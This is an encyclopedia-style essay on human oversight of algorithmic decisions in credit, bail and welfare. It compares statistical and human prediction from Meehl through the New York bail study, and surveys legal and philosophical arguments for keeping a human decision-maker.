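# Machine autonomy and human intervention in algorithmic decision-making

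## Automated decisions, human roles and the two positions

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, a decision about a particular person, such as whether she gets a loan, a benefit, a visa, a job interview or bail. The software may be a list of rules written by people or a statistical model trained on past cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both kinds in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The briefing names benefit claims, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit approvals among their uses. Organisations adopt such systems for speed and consistency. The dispute is over whether a person should still decide, or at least be able to change the result, when a program can do the job.

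### One loan application, three arrangements

Suppose a self-employed designer whose income fell last year because of parental leave asks a German bank for a loan. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), based on interviews by HIIG, a Berlin internet-research institute, describes the usual route for such an application. A credit bureau turns data such as her debts and repayment record into a score. The bank feeds the score into its own model, which estimates the risk of default and often returns a green light for approval, a red light for refusal or a yellow light for an unclear case. Most of these systems run on fixed if-then rules, and adaptive AI is still uncommon.

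The scoring step is profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her finances, reliability or likely behaviour. Profiling does not always lead to a decision, since a score may go unused. Software can also make decisions without profiling, as when a program rejects all applicants under 18 without evaluating them.

If the light is red and the refusal goes out, the designer has received an automated decision, meaning one that software produces about a person without meaningful human involvement. It is still automated if an adviser at the front desk tells the designer the result. HIIG found that front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority to decide when the signal is clear.

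The bank might instead let the software decide by default while a clerk watches and can step in, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. One adviser told HIIG about parents on leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker suggested processing the application by hand. But human review does not always favour the applicant. *Second Opinions*, a 2026 study, compared borrowers at the American lender LendingClub, which randomly selects some for verification and so opens the algorithm's decision to human review. Among borrowers with identical observable credit profiles, those who were verified paid significantly higher interest rates, and the reviewers' adjustments predicted later defaults beyond what the algorithm had predicted. Lawyers speak of human intervention when a person reviews an automated decision at the applicant's request.

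In the remaining arrangement, a clerk sees the score and makes the decision. German banks do this with yellow cases, which go to a risk analyst. Nothing takes effect until the analyst acts, so there is a human in the loop. The software provides decision support, meaning a score or recommendation for a person to weigh. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk tool that works this way. The tool leaves the lending decision to a reviewer and keeps its prediction, its explanations and the relevant lending policy separate so that the reviewer can inspect each. An analyst's decision to depart from the system's recommendation is called an override.

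Decision support can become automation without anyone changing the formal process. An analyst who accepts a score because the system produced it adds little, and the EDPS considers the result equivalent to an automated decision. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS proposes that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the decisions are automated and supervise the system accordingly.

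How a system is labelled matters a good deal, because organisations use the label in their defence. Palmiotto (2024) points out in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that automated systems in migration and asylum mostly assist officials rather than replace them. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and applicants with higher scores faced closer scrutiny. When the tool was challenged as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

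### Constituting a decision and correcting one

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are spatial metaphors that people use in different ways. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, found no definition that all disciplines accept. Computer scientists mostly mean the people who help to train a model, while regulators mean people who influence a system already in use. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI extended "on the loop" to cover intervention during a system's design.

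Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphors with a causal distinction. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. Her role is constitutive, and they compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without her, but she can prevent, change or override them. Her role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch. In the bank's case, a simple test is what happens when the clerk goes on holiday. The clerk was in the loop if the designer's application waits, and on the loop if the letter goes out anyway.

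The distinction falls between two adjacent levels of an influential engineering scale that ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level five, the computer acts if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. According to Baum and Laux, the person's role changes in kind between these levels, because the computer goes ahead without a response only at level six.

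A person can fill either role without thinking about the decisions. A clerk whose signature a bank requires before any decision takes effect is in the loop, even if she approves every recommendation unread. A colleague who only monitors the system and steps in twice a month may help applicants far more. Baum and Laux therefore reserve "human oversight" for people on the loop who have the preparation and the position to reduce the risks a system creates. They use this definition to contrast Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and so seems to require a person's approval. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and so calls for someone who can intervene. Baum and Laux argue that the ability to intervene can protect people better than required approval.

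What a supervisor can change also depends on timing. A supervisor at the bank could check refusals before the letters leave, look through last week's refusals, or set limits in advance on what the model may refuse. All three are corrective, but only the check before posting can change the designer's own result. The other two affect later applicants. A review requested by a refused applicant fits none of these neatly, since it comes after the decision has taken effect and can still reverse it. This gap in the scheme is awkward because such a review is the form of human involvement an affected person is most likely to meet.

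Reviewers in the same causal position can also differ in how they think. One analyst may form a view from the designer's accounts and then compare it with the score. Another may have worked with scores for so long that they shape how she sees applicants. Only the first offers an independent check. Baum and Laux treat this difference as a separate dimension and admit that it comes in degrees.

### Technocentrism and anthropocentrism

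Technocentrism is the position that the quality of the outcome should settle who decides. The strongest argument for it is that an applicant who would have repaid a loan is harmed by being refused it, even if a person made the mistake. If a tested rule makes fewer such mistakes, requiring a person to decide means that more applicants are wrongly refused. A rule also treats identical files identically, and its owners can count and correct its errors, which is hard to do with errors caused by a clerk's mood. A consistent technocentrist gives the decision to people where they decide better.

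Whether a model makes "better" credit decisions than an analyst depends on the standard, which someone has to choose before comparing them. For a lender, according to Züger and colleagues, a good credit decision is at least profitable, legally compliant and associated with few defaults. Other standards may matter too, such as non-discrimination and the absence of arbitrariness. A model can do better than an analyst on defaults but worse on another of these measures.

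Anthropocentrism is the position that people should keep authority over decisions about people, for reasons beyond accuracy. In its strongest form, the position would hold even if software could predict perfectly, because a refusal is something one party does to another. On this view, the designer is owed a decision-maker who can hear what the data leave out, who could have decided otherwise and who must stand behind the result. If no person made the decision to refuse her, she has nobody to argue with, even if the refusal was correct. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from human dignity that credit approval, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services should never be left entirely to automated systems. It asks that humans keep the "final say or review" in these fields. Those are different demands, because a final say puts a person in the loop, whereas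 review can leave the software deciding by default.

Evidence of fewer errors would change a technocentrist's mind but not a strict anthropocentrist's, which is one way to tell the positions apart. Many defences of human involvement are technocentric by this test. HIIG's case for risk analysts, for instance, rests largely on their ability to catch special circumstances that fixed rules miss, which is a claim about results that measurement could disprove.

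Authors use these labels in other senses too. *Co-constructing Shared Values and Ethical Practice for the Next Generation* (2022) uses "techno-centric" to criticise ethics courses organised around particular technologies instead of social uses. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that one author uses "human-centred" AI to mean systems that people find intuitive, while another uses it to mean greater human control over automation. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte (2024), in *Do we really need a “Digital Humanism”?*, consider anthropocentrism a fault because it places humans above machines and, by implication, above the rest of the living world.

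Buongiorno and Chiaramonte's critique also helps to separate two claims that anthropocentrists often conflate, that decisions should serve people and that people should make them. For the first, they quote digital humanists, a movement that wants people at the centre of technology, as saying that "technology is for people and not the other way around". For the second, they quote a contributor to the same volume who holds that human beings should always take final decisions, especially those affecting other people. A technocentrist can accept the first claim and conclude that the more accurate machine should therefore decide. Conversely, a human loan officer chasing a sales target satisfies the second without serving the applicant. Deriving the second claim from the first requires a further premise, either that people make decisions that serve people better, which can be tested against evidence,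 or that receiving a human decision is itself part of being well served, which is a moral claim.

### The objection that the choice is false

Some critics reject the opposition between human and machine because people design, buy, configure and run every system. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined three EU policy documents on AI from 2018 and 2019. The documents describe AI as acting, learning and threatening, but leave out its developers and the organisations that install it. They mention humans only in the abstract, as a person whose autonomy is at risk and an overseer who will protect it. Koulu argues that this framing draws attention to the operator nearest the machine and away from institutions and market structures, which competition law, for example, could address. Keeping a human in the loop remains the EU legislator's primary safeguard against automation's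 risks, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), and it reproduces the same division between human and machine.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver advises anyone who cannot find the human in the loop to "look for a bigger loop". *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) quotes the line from his work on a music recommendation company, but it also applies to the bank, where people chose the model, drew the line between yellow and red, and decided how to count income from a year of parental leave. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish two of the people involved: a strategic decision-maker, who introduces the system and sets its goals, and a practical decision-maker, who oversees its recommendations and makes the final decisions. On a standard machine-learning dataset, they showed that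 the practical decision-maker can change results significantly even when allowed only a few departures from the algorithm. Bächle takes the objection furthest in *The age of machine autonomy?*, arguing that no person or machine is self-sufficient, so autonomy describes the relations between them rather than a property of either.

The objection seems right about responsibility, but it does not settle the dispute. If any human contribution at any stage were enough to make a decision human, no decision would count as automated, and legal limits on automated decisions would never apply. The manager who drew the line between yellow and red decided about a class of applicants and never saw the designer's file. There is still a choice about whether somebody should read that file before the refusal takes effect. Züger and colleagues partly accommodate the critics by extending "human in the loop"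 to everyone whose role, at any stage of a system's life, significantly affects the quality of its decisions. This includes people who would otherwise be overlooked, but the term no longer separates the analyst who reads a file from the engineer who built the model.

### Rights and accountability

European law treats much of what is at stake as a matter of fundamental rights. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal value as the EU's founding treaties, as Ljungholm (2026) notes, protects five that automated decisions can affect:

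- Human dignity requires institutions to treat each person as an end in herself and never merely as a record to sort.
- Data protection entitles her to fair processing of her data, to see what others hold about her and to have mistakes corrected.
- Equality forbids unjustified disadvantage on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin, a live issue in credit because AI scoring may widen access to loans and may also discriminate against historically disadvantaged communities, as Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, observe.
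- Good administration obliges public bodies (in the Charter's own wording, those of the EU) to act impartially, hear the person concerned and give reasons, so it matters to a benefit claimant more than to a bank customer.
- An effective remedy means that someone whose rights an organisation has violated can take the matter to an independent tribunal.

Laws outside Europe also address this concern. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, finds a right to a human decision-maker in recent US state consumer laws and a right to reject certain solely automated decisions in China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

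Palmiotto writes that Article 22 of the GDPR reflected a fear that full automation would harm dignity and let human decision-makers abandon their accountability. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) describes responsibility as answering for a decision, whether by justifying it, amending it or bearing the consequences. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to a second party who can judge the explanation and impose consequences, such as a court, a regulator or an employer. A program can generate reasons for refusing the designer's loan, but no court can fine it. The bank can be held accountable, and so can the analyst, who answers to the bank. The EDPS warns that adding a person to the process should not become a way of deflecting that duty. Züger and colleagues make the same point from the employee's side, arguing that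 nobody in the loop should be liable for a decision they cannot influence.

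## The evidence that statistical rules decide better, from 1954

Technocentrism rests on the factual claim that a rule makes fewer mistakes than a person judging the same cases. Psychologists began testing this long before banks automated lending, often with formulas that a clerk could work out on paper. They compared a formula alone with a person alone, so their results do not show how well a person judges when she can see the formula's output.

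### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to combine the facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert combines them using her own judgment. In the statistical method, which psychologists also call mechanical or actuarial, a fixed rule such as an equation combines them, and everyone who applies it gets the same answer. The methods differ only in how they combine the facts, so the equation can include an expert's own impressions.

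Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the statistical method did as well or better in all of them. The earliest comparison they know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

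In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude test and the high-school record did about as well for women and better for men. Wittman's 1941 study compared how well psychiatric staff and a 30-item scale predicted the response of patients with schizophrenia to electroshock. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. Many of the scale's items were impressions of the patient's character, the kind of judgment the staff made every day.

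Meehl's book prompted many more comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction. It included a study only if both methods had the same information or one had all of the other's information plus more. In most of the studies the human had more information than the formula, and the human never had less.

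Grove and Meehl, summarising the same analysis, counted one method as better only if its lead was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that measure the formula did better in 64 studies, the two were roughly tied in 64, and the human did better in 8. Those eight had no field or profession in common, and neither experience nor training made much difference to how well the experts did. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to award ties to the formula because it usually costs less. That is reasonable if only cost and accuracy matter, but the ties also mean that somebody who values a human decision for its own sake could often have had one with little or no loss of accuracy.

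### Why crude formulas do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a good formula often does not need carefully chosen weights. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model "proper" if a statistical procedure chose the weights to fit known outcomes as closely as possible, and "improper" if the weights were chosen any other way, such as by making them all equal.

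In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells the example that people remember, a rule that subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 scored zero or more, and all 12 unhappy couples scored below zero. Dawes's evidence on experts matters more here. The figures below are correlations between forecasts and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

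| Outcome | Human judges | Model of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Researchers built the "model of each judge" by fitting a linear model to the judge's own forecasts, then used it in place of the judge. Although the model was fitted without data on the true outcomes, it predicted them better than the judge did. The usual explanation is that the model is more consistent. A clinician who sees the same file on Monday and on Thursday may give two different forecasts because she is tired or has just seen a striking case. The model applies her average policy every time, without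 that variation.

Consistency is only part of the explanation, though, because models with random weights did about as well as models of the judges. The random weights were random only in size, not in direction, so better test scores always counted in an applicant's favour. Dawes concluded that the experts' weights reflected little knowledge beyond whether each fact counted for or against an applicant.

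Weights matter so little because different weightings tend to produce similar rankings. For example, one rule might score people by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are unrelated facts, each scaled to a variance of 1. The covariance of the two scores is 4 and the variance of each is 5, so they correlate at 4/5, or .80, even though the first rule gives Y twice the weight of X and the second does the reverse.

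Adding facts together also cancels some of the error in each. If M standardised facts have correlations r₁, r₂ and so on with the outcome, and an average correlation of r̄ with one another, their equally weighted sum correlates with the outcome at

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄).

If three unrelated facts each correlate at .30 with the outcome, their sum correlates with it at .52. If the facts correlate at .50 with one another, the sum's correlation with the outcome falls to .37, because each fact partly repeats the others.

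Equal weights have limits. They make sense only after someone has put the facts on a common scale, since otherwise a test score of 700 would count far more than a grade average of 3.5. Dawes also estimated that fitted weights overtake equal ones at about 15 or 20 past cases per fact. A large lender has far more cases than that, so the finding is more useful as evidence of how easily a formula can beat an expert than as a guide to modern credit scoring.

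Bankers, like clinicians, did worse on average than a simple rule. In a study by Libby that Dawes reports, 43 loan officers chose five financial ratios and used them to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave the right answer 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better.

Dawes thought experts were still useful because people are good at knowing what to look for, even though they are bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the doctors' codings did. A lender that followed Dawes's view would still need people to decide which features of an application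 matter, but not to weigh those features for each applicant.

Dawes saw this as an ethical matter as well as a technical one. He wrote that rejecting the better method because it reduces people to numbers was "cheating the people we serve". The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further, suggesting that experts should sometimes hand their caseload to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve". The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

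### The New York bail study

Many of the psychologists' comparisons had outcomes only for the people who had been selected. A study of hiring, for example, might cover only the people an employer had hired, so it couldn't show whether the rejected applicants would have done well. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem when it compared New York City's bail judges with a machine-learning model.

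After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, which makes bail unusually suitable for comparing judges' predictions with those of a statistical rule. For the same reason, "crime" in the study's New York results normally means a missed court date.

For their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues took 758,027 cases from arrests between 2008 and 2013 in which a judge had made a release decision, and set about 203,000 of them aside for a final check. They trained their model on 80% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 20%. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

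Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those missed a court date. No one knows what the jailed defendants would have done, and guessing from similar people who went free could mislead. Suppose judges jail every young defendant who has a gang tattoo, correctly treating the tattoo as a warning. If the records do not mention tattoos, a researcher would see only the safer young defendants go free and would conclude that young defendants in general are safe to release.

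The first step avoided guessing by using only data on people whom judges had released. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. Judges might simply have been reluctant to jail anyone.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so the two groups see similar defendants. If strict judges were applying the same ranking with a lower tolerance for risk, the extra people they jailed should have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges let go. But the second most lenient fifth of judges drew only about a third of their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, a group large enough to supply all of them.

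The lenient judges had released these people, so the researchers knew their outcomes and could calculate what would have happened if the model had chosen which of them to jail. Moving from the most lenient fifth of judges to the next raised detention by 6.6 percentage points and cut missed court dates by 9.9%. The model could have achieved the same cut by raising detention by 2.8 points.

The headline estimates come from a broader simulation in which the model re-ranked all the defendants. It would have released some people whom the judges had jailed, so here the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants. In the published version, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

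Kleinberg and colleagues then tested how much these estimates depended on the guesses by assuming the worst case, in which every defendant jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. The model still did better than the judges, but its gains shrank to 58% of the estimated fall in missed court dates and 44% of the estimated fall in detention, or reductions of roughly 14% and 19%.

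They also built a model of the judges' own decisions, much as Dawes and his contemporaries had done with clinicians, and it too outperformed the judges. On average, what judges noticed in court that wasn't in the records, such as a defendant's demeanour, seems to have made their decisions worse.

Logistic regression, a much older technique, would have delivered about four-fifths of the gains. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large US counties, the estimated gains were smaller than in New York but still substantial, at either 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less detention.

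Without a constraint on racial composition, the model would have left the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail about the same, at 90.1% compared with 88.9% under the judges. A version that could not increase that share reduced missed court dates by almost as much. Missing outcomes make it hard to establish whether an algorithm discriminates, and *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops methods for dealing with this problem in bail decisions.

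All these gains are simulated on the assumption that every recommendation takes effect, whereas real judges can ignore risk scores. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such tools as decision support, and did not propose that the model should decide. But they showed fairly convincingly that the judges ranked defendants poorly by the standard the law had set.

### Losing faith in a formula

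People often refuse to use formulas, which is odd if formulas do so well. Dawes recalled a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because the formula made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who did better.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reproduced this reaction in experiments. Some participants first watched an algorithm make forecasts. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. The researchers found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

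In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly. This suggests that a small power to override may be worth giving people because it helps them accept the algorithm, whether or not their changes improve the forecasts.

The 2015 paper measured how people respond to an algorithm after they see it fail. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complained that others cite it as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general, and found that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. A lender's staff may therefore trust a new scoring system too readily and then drop it after one embarrassing refusal, and neither reaction is much evidence of the system's accuracy.

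### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known exception to his case. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. A broken leg is so rare that past data would not have given it a weight in the formula, but its effect is obvious without one. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, describes his treatment of clinical reasoning as even-handed.

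People see too many broken-leg exceptions. An override improves results only if the person can tell real exceptions from false ones, and people have generally done this poorly. Clinicians usually had more information than the formula but rarely predicted better. Bail judges could see the defendant, yet they would have done better by sticking to their own average policy. Exceptions can also harm someone else. Dawes pointed out that when places are limited, admitting a low-scoring student for a special talent means rejecting a higher-scoring one whose talents nobody looked into.

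Credit offers some evidence for human judgment, since the LendingClub reviewers in *Second Opinions* evidently knew something the algorithm did not. The designer whose income fell during parental leave also seems to resemble the broken-leg case, because the drop has a known and temporary cause. But parental leave is common enough that a bank could record it and let the model learn how it relates to repayment. That would help every such applicant, including those who never reach a sympathetic adviser. A person is really needed only for exceptions so unusual that nobody thought to record them.

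### Whether the prediction fits the decision

A model can predict better than a person and still make worse decisions, because the decision-maker may have aims the model does not measure. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoffs. They chose to study bail because the law gives judges a narrow aim there, and they warn against extending the result to sentencing. A sentence has to reflect deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending, so a model that predicts reoffending better than a judge would not necessarily pass better sentences.

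A formula can combine several aims if people first state them. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what they cared about and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how to weigh these, so the researchers weighted them equally. The formula selected a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three counts, and the city council accepted it, probably more easily because no side had to give anything up. When aims conflict, as when a lender must give up profit to widen access to credit, equal weighting is as much a political choice as any other weighting.

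### How predictable people are

A statistical rule can predict better than an expert and still predict poorly. The predictions of Dawes's admissions formula correlated at about .4 with later faculty ratings, compared with about .2 for the committee's. A dean told him that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation among students is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown that any method could predict the other 84%. Careers depend partly on luck, illness and colleagues, which don't appear in an application.

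Later and larger efforts have had similar limits. In the Fragile Families Challenge, reported by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's early lives to predict outcomes at age 15, such as school grades. The best entries did only slightly better than a model with four variables. US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses over 130 variables, for more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than online workers with little or no experience of the task. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* also cautions that algorithms do not necessarily outperform people when uncertainty is deep.

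These results come from particular models and datasets. Better software may improve on them, but it cannot recover information missing from the data. In the New York study, about 44% of the released defendants whom the model rated as the highest risk came back to court as required. Jailing that whole group would be more accurate than the judges' decisions, but it would still lock up many people who would have returned.

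Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan built a general critique on such problems in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and making decisions about them on that basis. They argue that it has seven recurring flaws. Predictability is limited, and accurate predictions do not always lead to good decisions. Developers often measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes, and train models on people unlike those the models will be used on. Performance differs between social groups in ways that technical fixes cannot correct. People change their behaviour to suit the model, and giving them a real chance to contest decisions reduces the promised savings. Since predictive optimization's claim to legitimacy rests on accuracy and efficiency, they conclude that developers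 should have to answer these objections before anyone uses such a system.

Several of the objections apply to people as well. A judge who jails a defendant for fear that she will flee is also predicting from a limited record, and the New York judges predicted less accurately than the model. Replacing the model with a judge would not make the defendant more predictable. The critique is strongest where an institution could do something other than predict. A court worried about missed hearings can send reminders or pay bus fares, and a lender unsure about an applicant can start with a smaller loan. Comparing judges and models only on whom to jail leaves out these options.

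## The arguments for a human decision-maker, from 1976

Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have argued for keeping human decision-makers for reasons that would still hold even if algorithms' predictions improved. Some of these reasons require a person to make the decision, while others require only that a person can review it.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the 1960s psychotherapist chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in his 1976 book. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short online guide to the book, describes deciding as a computation that could eventually be programmed, and choosing as the product of judgment, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotion.

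In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but wrote that "they ought not be given such tasks". He thought they might even reach correct answers, but always on grounds that nobody should be willing to accept. He also wrote, in a line reproduced by Today in Science History, that however intelligent computers become, their intelligence must remain "alien to genuine human problems and concerns".

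He argued that some decisions call for choice, which requires qualities such as compassion and wisdom. Since computers will always lack these qualities, he concluded, nobody should let them make such decisions, however well they perform. He also worried about society at large because, as *The Limits of Computation* recounts, he believed that computers had amplified an existing pressure on people to see themselves as mechanisms.

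One reply is that a defendant whom a court rightly releases has little reason to complain that the reasoning was alien. Another is that the distinction supports keeping fewer human decision-makers than it seems to. A loan officer who checks income against a fixed table and a benefits clerk who applies an age limit are both deciding, in Weizenbaum's sense, so his argument gives no reason to keep either of them. It needs an account of which decisions call for judgment and why the people affected should care.

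Later writers have offered many such accounts. In *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, Noto La Diega lists ten arguments against algorithmic decisions, including those from intuition, empathy, pluralism and the danger of technocracy. The five main arguments in the wider debate concern dignity, individual justice, being heard, role reversal and legitimacy.

### What a right to a human decision would add

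The fullest reply to these arguments is *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020). It considers cases in which the state uses machine learning to hand out benefits or burdens, such as welfare and bail. Huq argues that a right to some human contribution would be empty, since people design every system. The right must therefore mean that somebody exercises judgment after the machine has classified the individual.

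Anyone who defends the right therefore has to explain why judgment at that moment is worth more than the judgment that went into the design. Huq thinks accuracy can't be the reason, because where a person and a machine can both perform a task, the machine will often make fewer mistakes. American courts also treat accuracy as a property of a whole system. They accept that some innocent people will go to prison under the standard of "beyond reasonable doubt", so a wrong result does not by itself prove that the procedure wronged anyone.

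### Dignity

The argument from dignity starts with Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Software that sorts records handles a person as an object with attributes, so the process wrongs the person even if the result is correct. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down hijacked planes, because the law treated those on board as objects. Many people seem to share the intuition. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) studied how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions, and some participants found the very idea of deciding something important from past data unfair.

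In Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, the people have destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years because they see machines as a threat. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword asks in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* whether we should do the same for the sake of human dignity. He thinks not, though he recommends some caution.

Brownsword distinguishes several meanings of dignity. Some people treat dignity as a basis for individual rights, and others as a source of duties to oneself and the community. He puts a more basic sense beneath both, in which people show their dignity by freely doing what they judge to be right when they could have done wrong. In this sense, someone who lets a digital assistant settle all her moral dilemmas endangers her own dignity. At the bank, the dignity of the analyst who no longer forms a view would be at risk, as well as that of the designer whose application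 she handles.

It also changes what protects dignity. Suppose a community debates how driverless cars should behave in a crash and agrees that they should minimise deaths. When a car later swerves, no person is in the loop, but people have already made the moral judgment. Brownsword would therefore ask whether the design reflects the considered moral judgment of its designers and of the communities that endorse it. He considers it a mistake to ask instead whether a human was in the loop at the moment of death. He calls the agreed terms a "social licence" and proposes national commissions to help work them out.

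He makes exceptions. If a car in a tunnel must kill either its passenger or a child, reasonable people disagree about which it should kill, and he suggests that users might have to enter their own moral view. He also sees criminal-justice risk scoring as an obvious threat to dignity, at least for those who connect dignity with due process and individual rights. A social licence is less reassuring there, because few people in the majority that grants it will ever be scored.

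Huq considers "dignity" too vague to give the argument much support without a fuller theory behind it, and cites a survey that found five different uses of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. He also doubts that people treat each other more respectfully than machines treat them. An impersonal form could spare a welfare claimant from having to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike her. Users of Woebot, a therapy program that is in effect a descendant of ELIZA, reportedly find it easier to talk to than a person because they do not feel judged.

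This is a good objection to forcing everyone to deal with a human, but a weaker one to letting people ask for a human, since a claimant who prefers the form need not ask. It also does not fully answer the Kantian argument that a process can wrong someone who feels perfectly comfortable with it. However, a clerk who approves refusals without reading them also treats applicants as records. The Kantian argument therefore supports an attentive decision-maker, and merely adding a human would not satisfy it.

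### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A statistical model generalises from earlier cases, and more data only refines those generalisations. Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees the same conflict in courts, which have traditionally learned about a defendant by carefully evaluating that person, whereas a predictive algorithm takes its authority from patterns in a population.

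Binns acknowledges two problems with this kind of justice. It has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and organisations may apply human judgment unevenly. The German banks' traffic lights illustrate the second problem. An analyst considers the yellow cases on their merits, but an applicant with a red light may get no such attention, even though she has more at stake.

Huq replies that sound human judgment also depends on generalisation. Governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on population-wide evidence, and few people think this insults them as individuals. A model can also use facts about the individual, while an official may rely on statistics.

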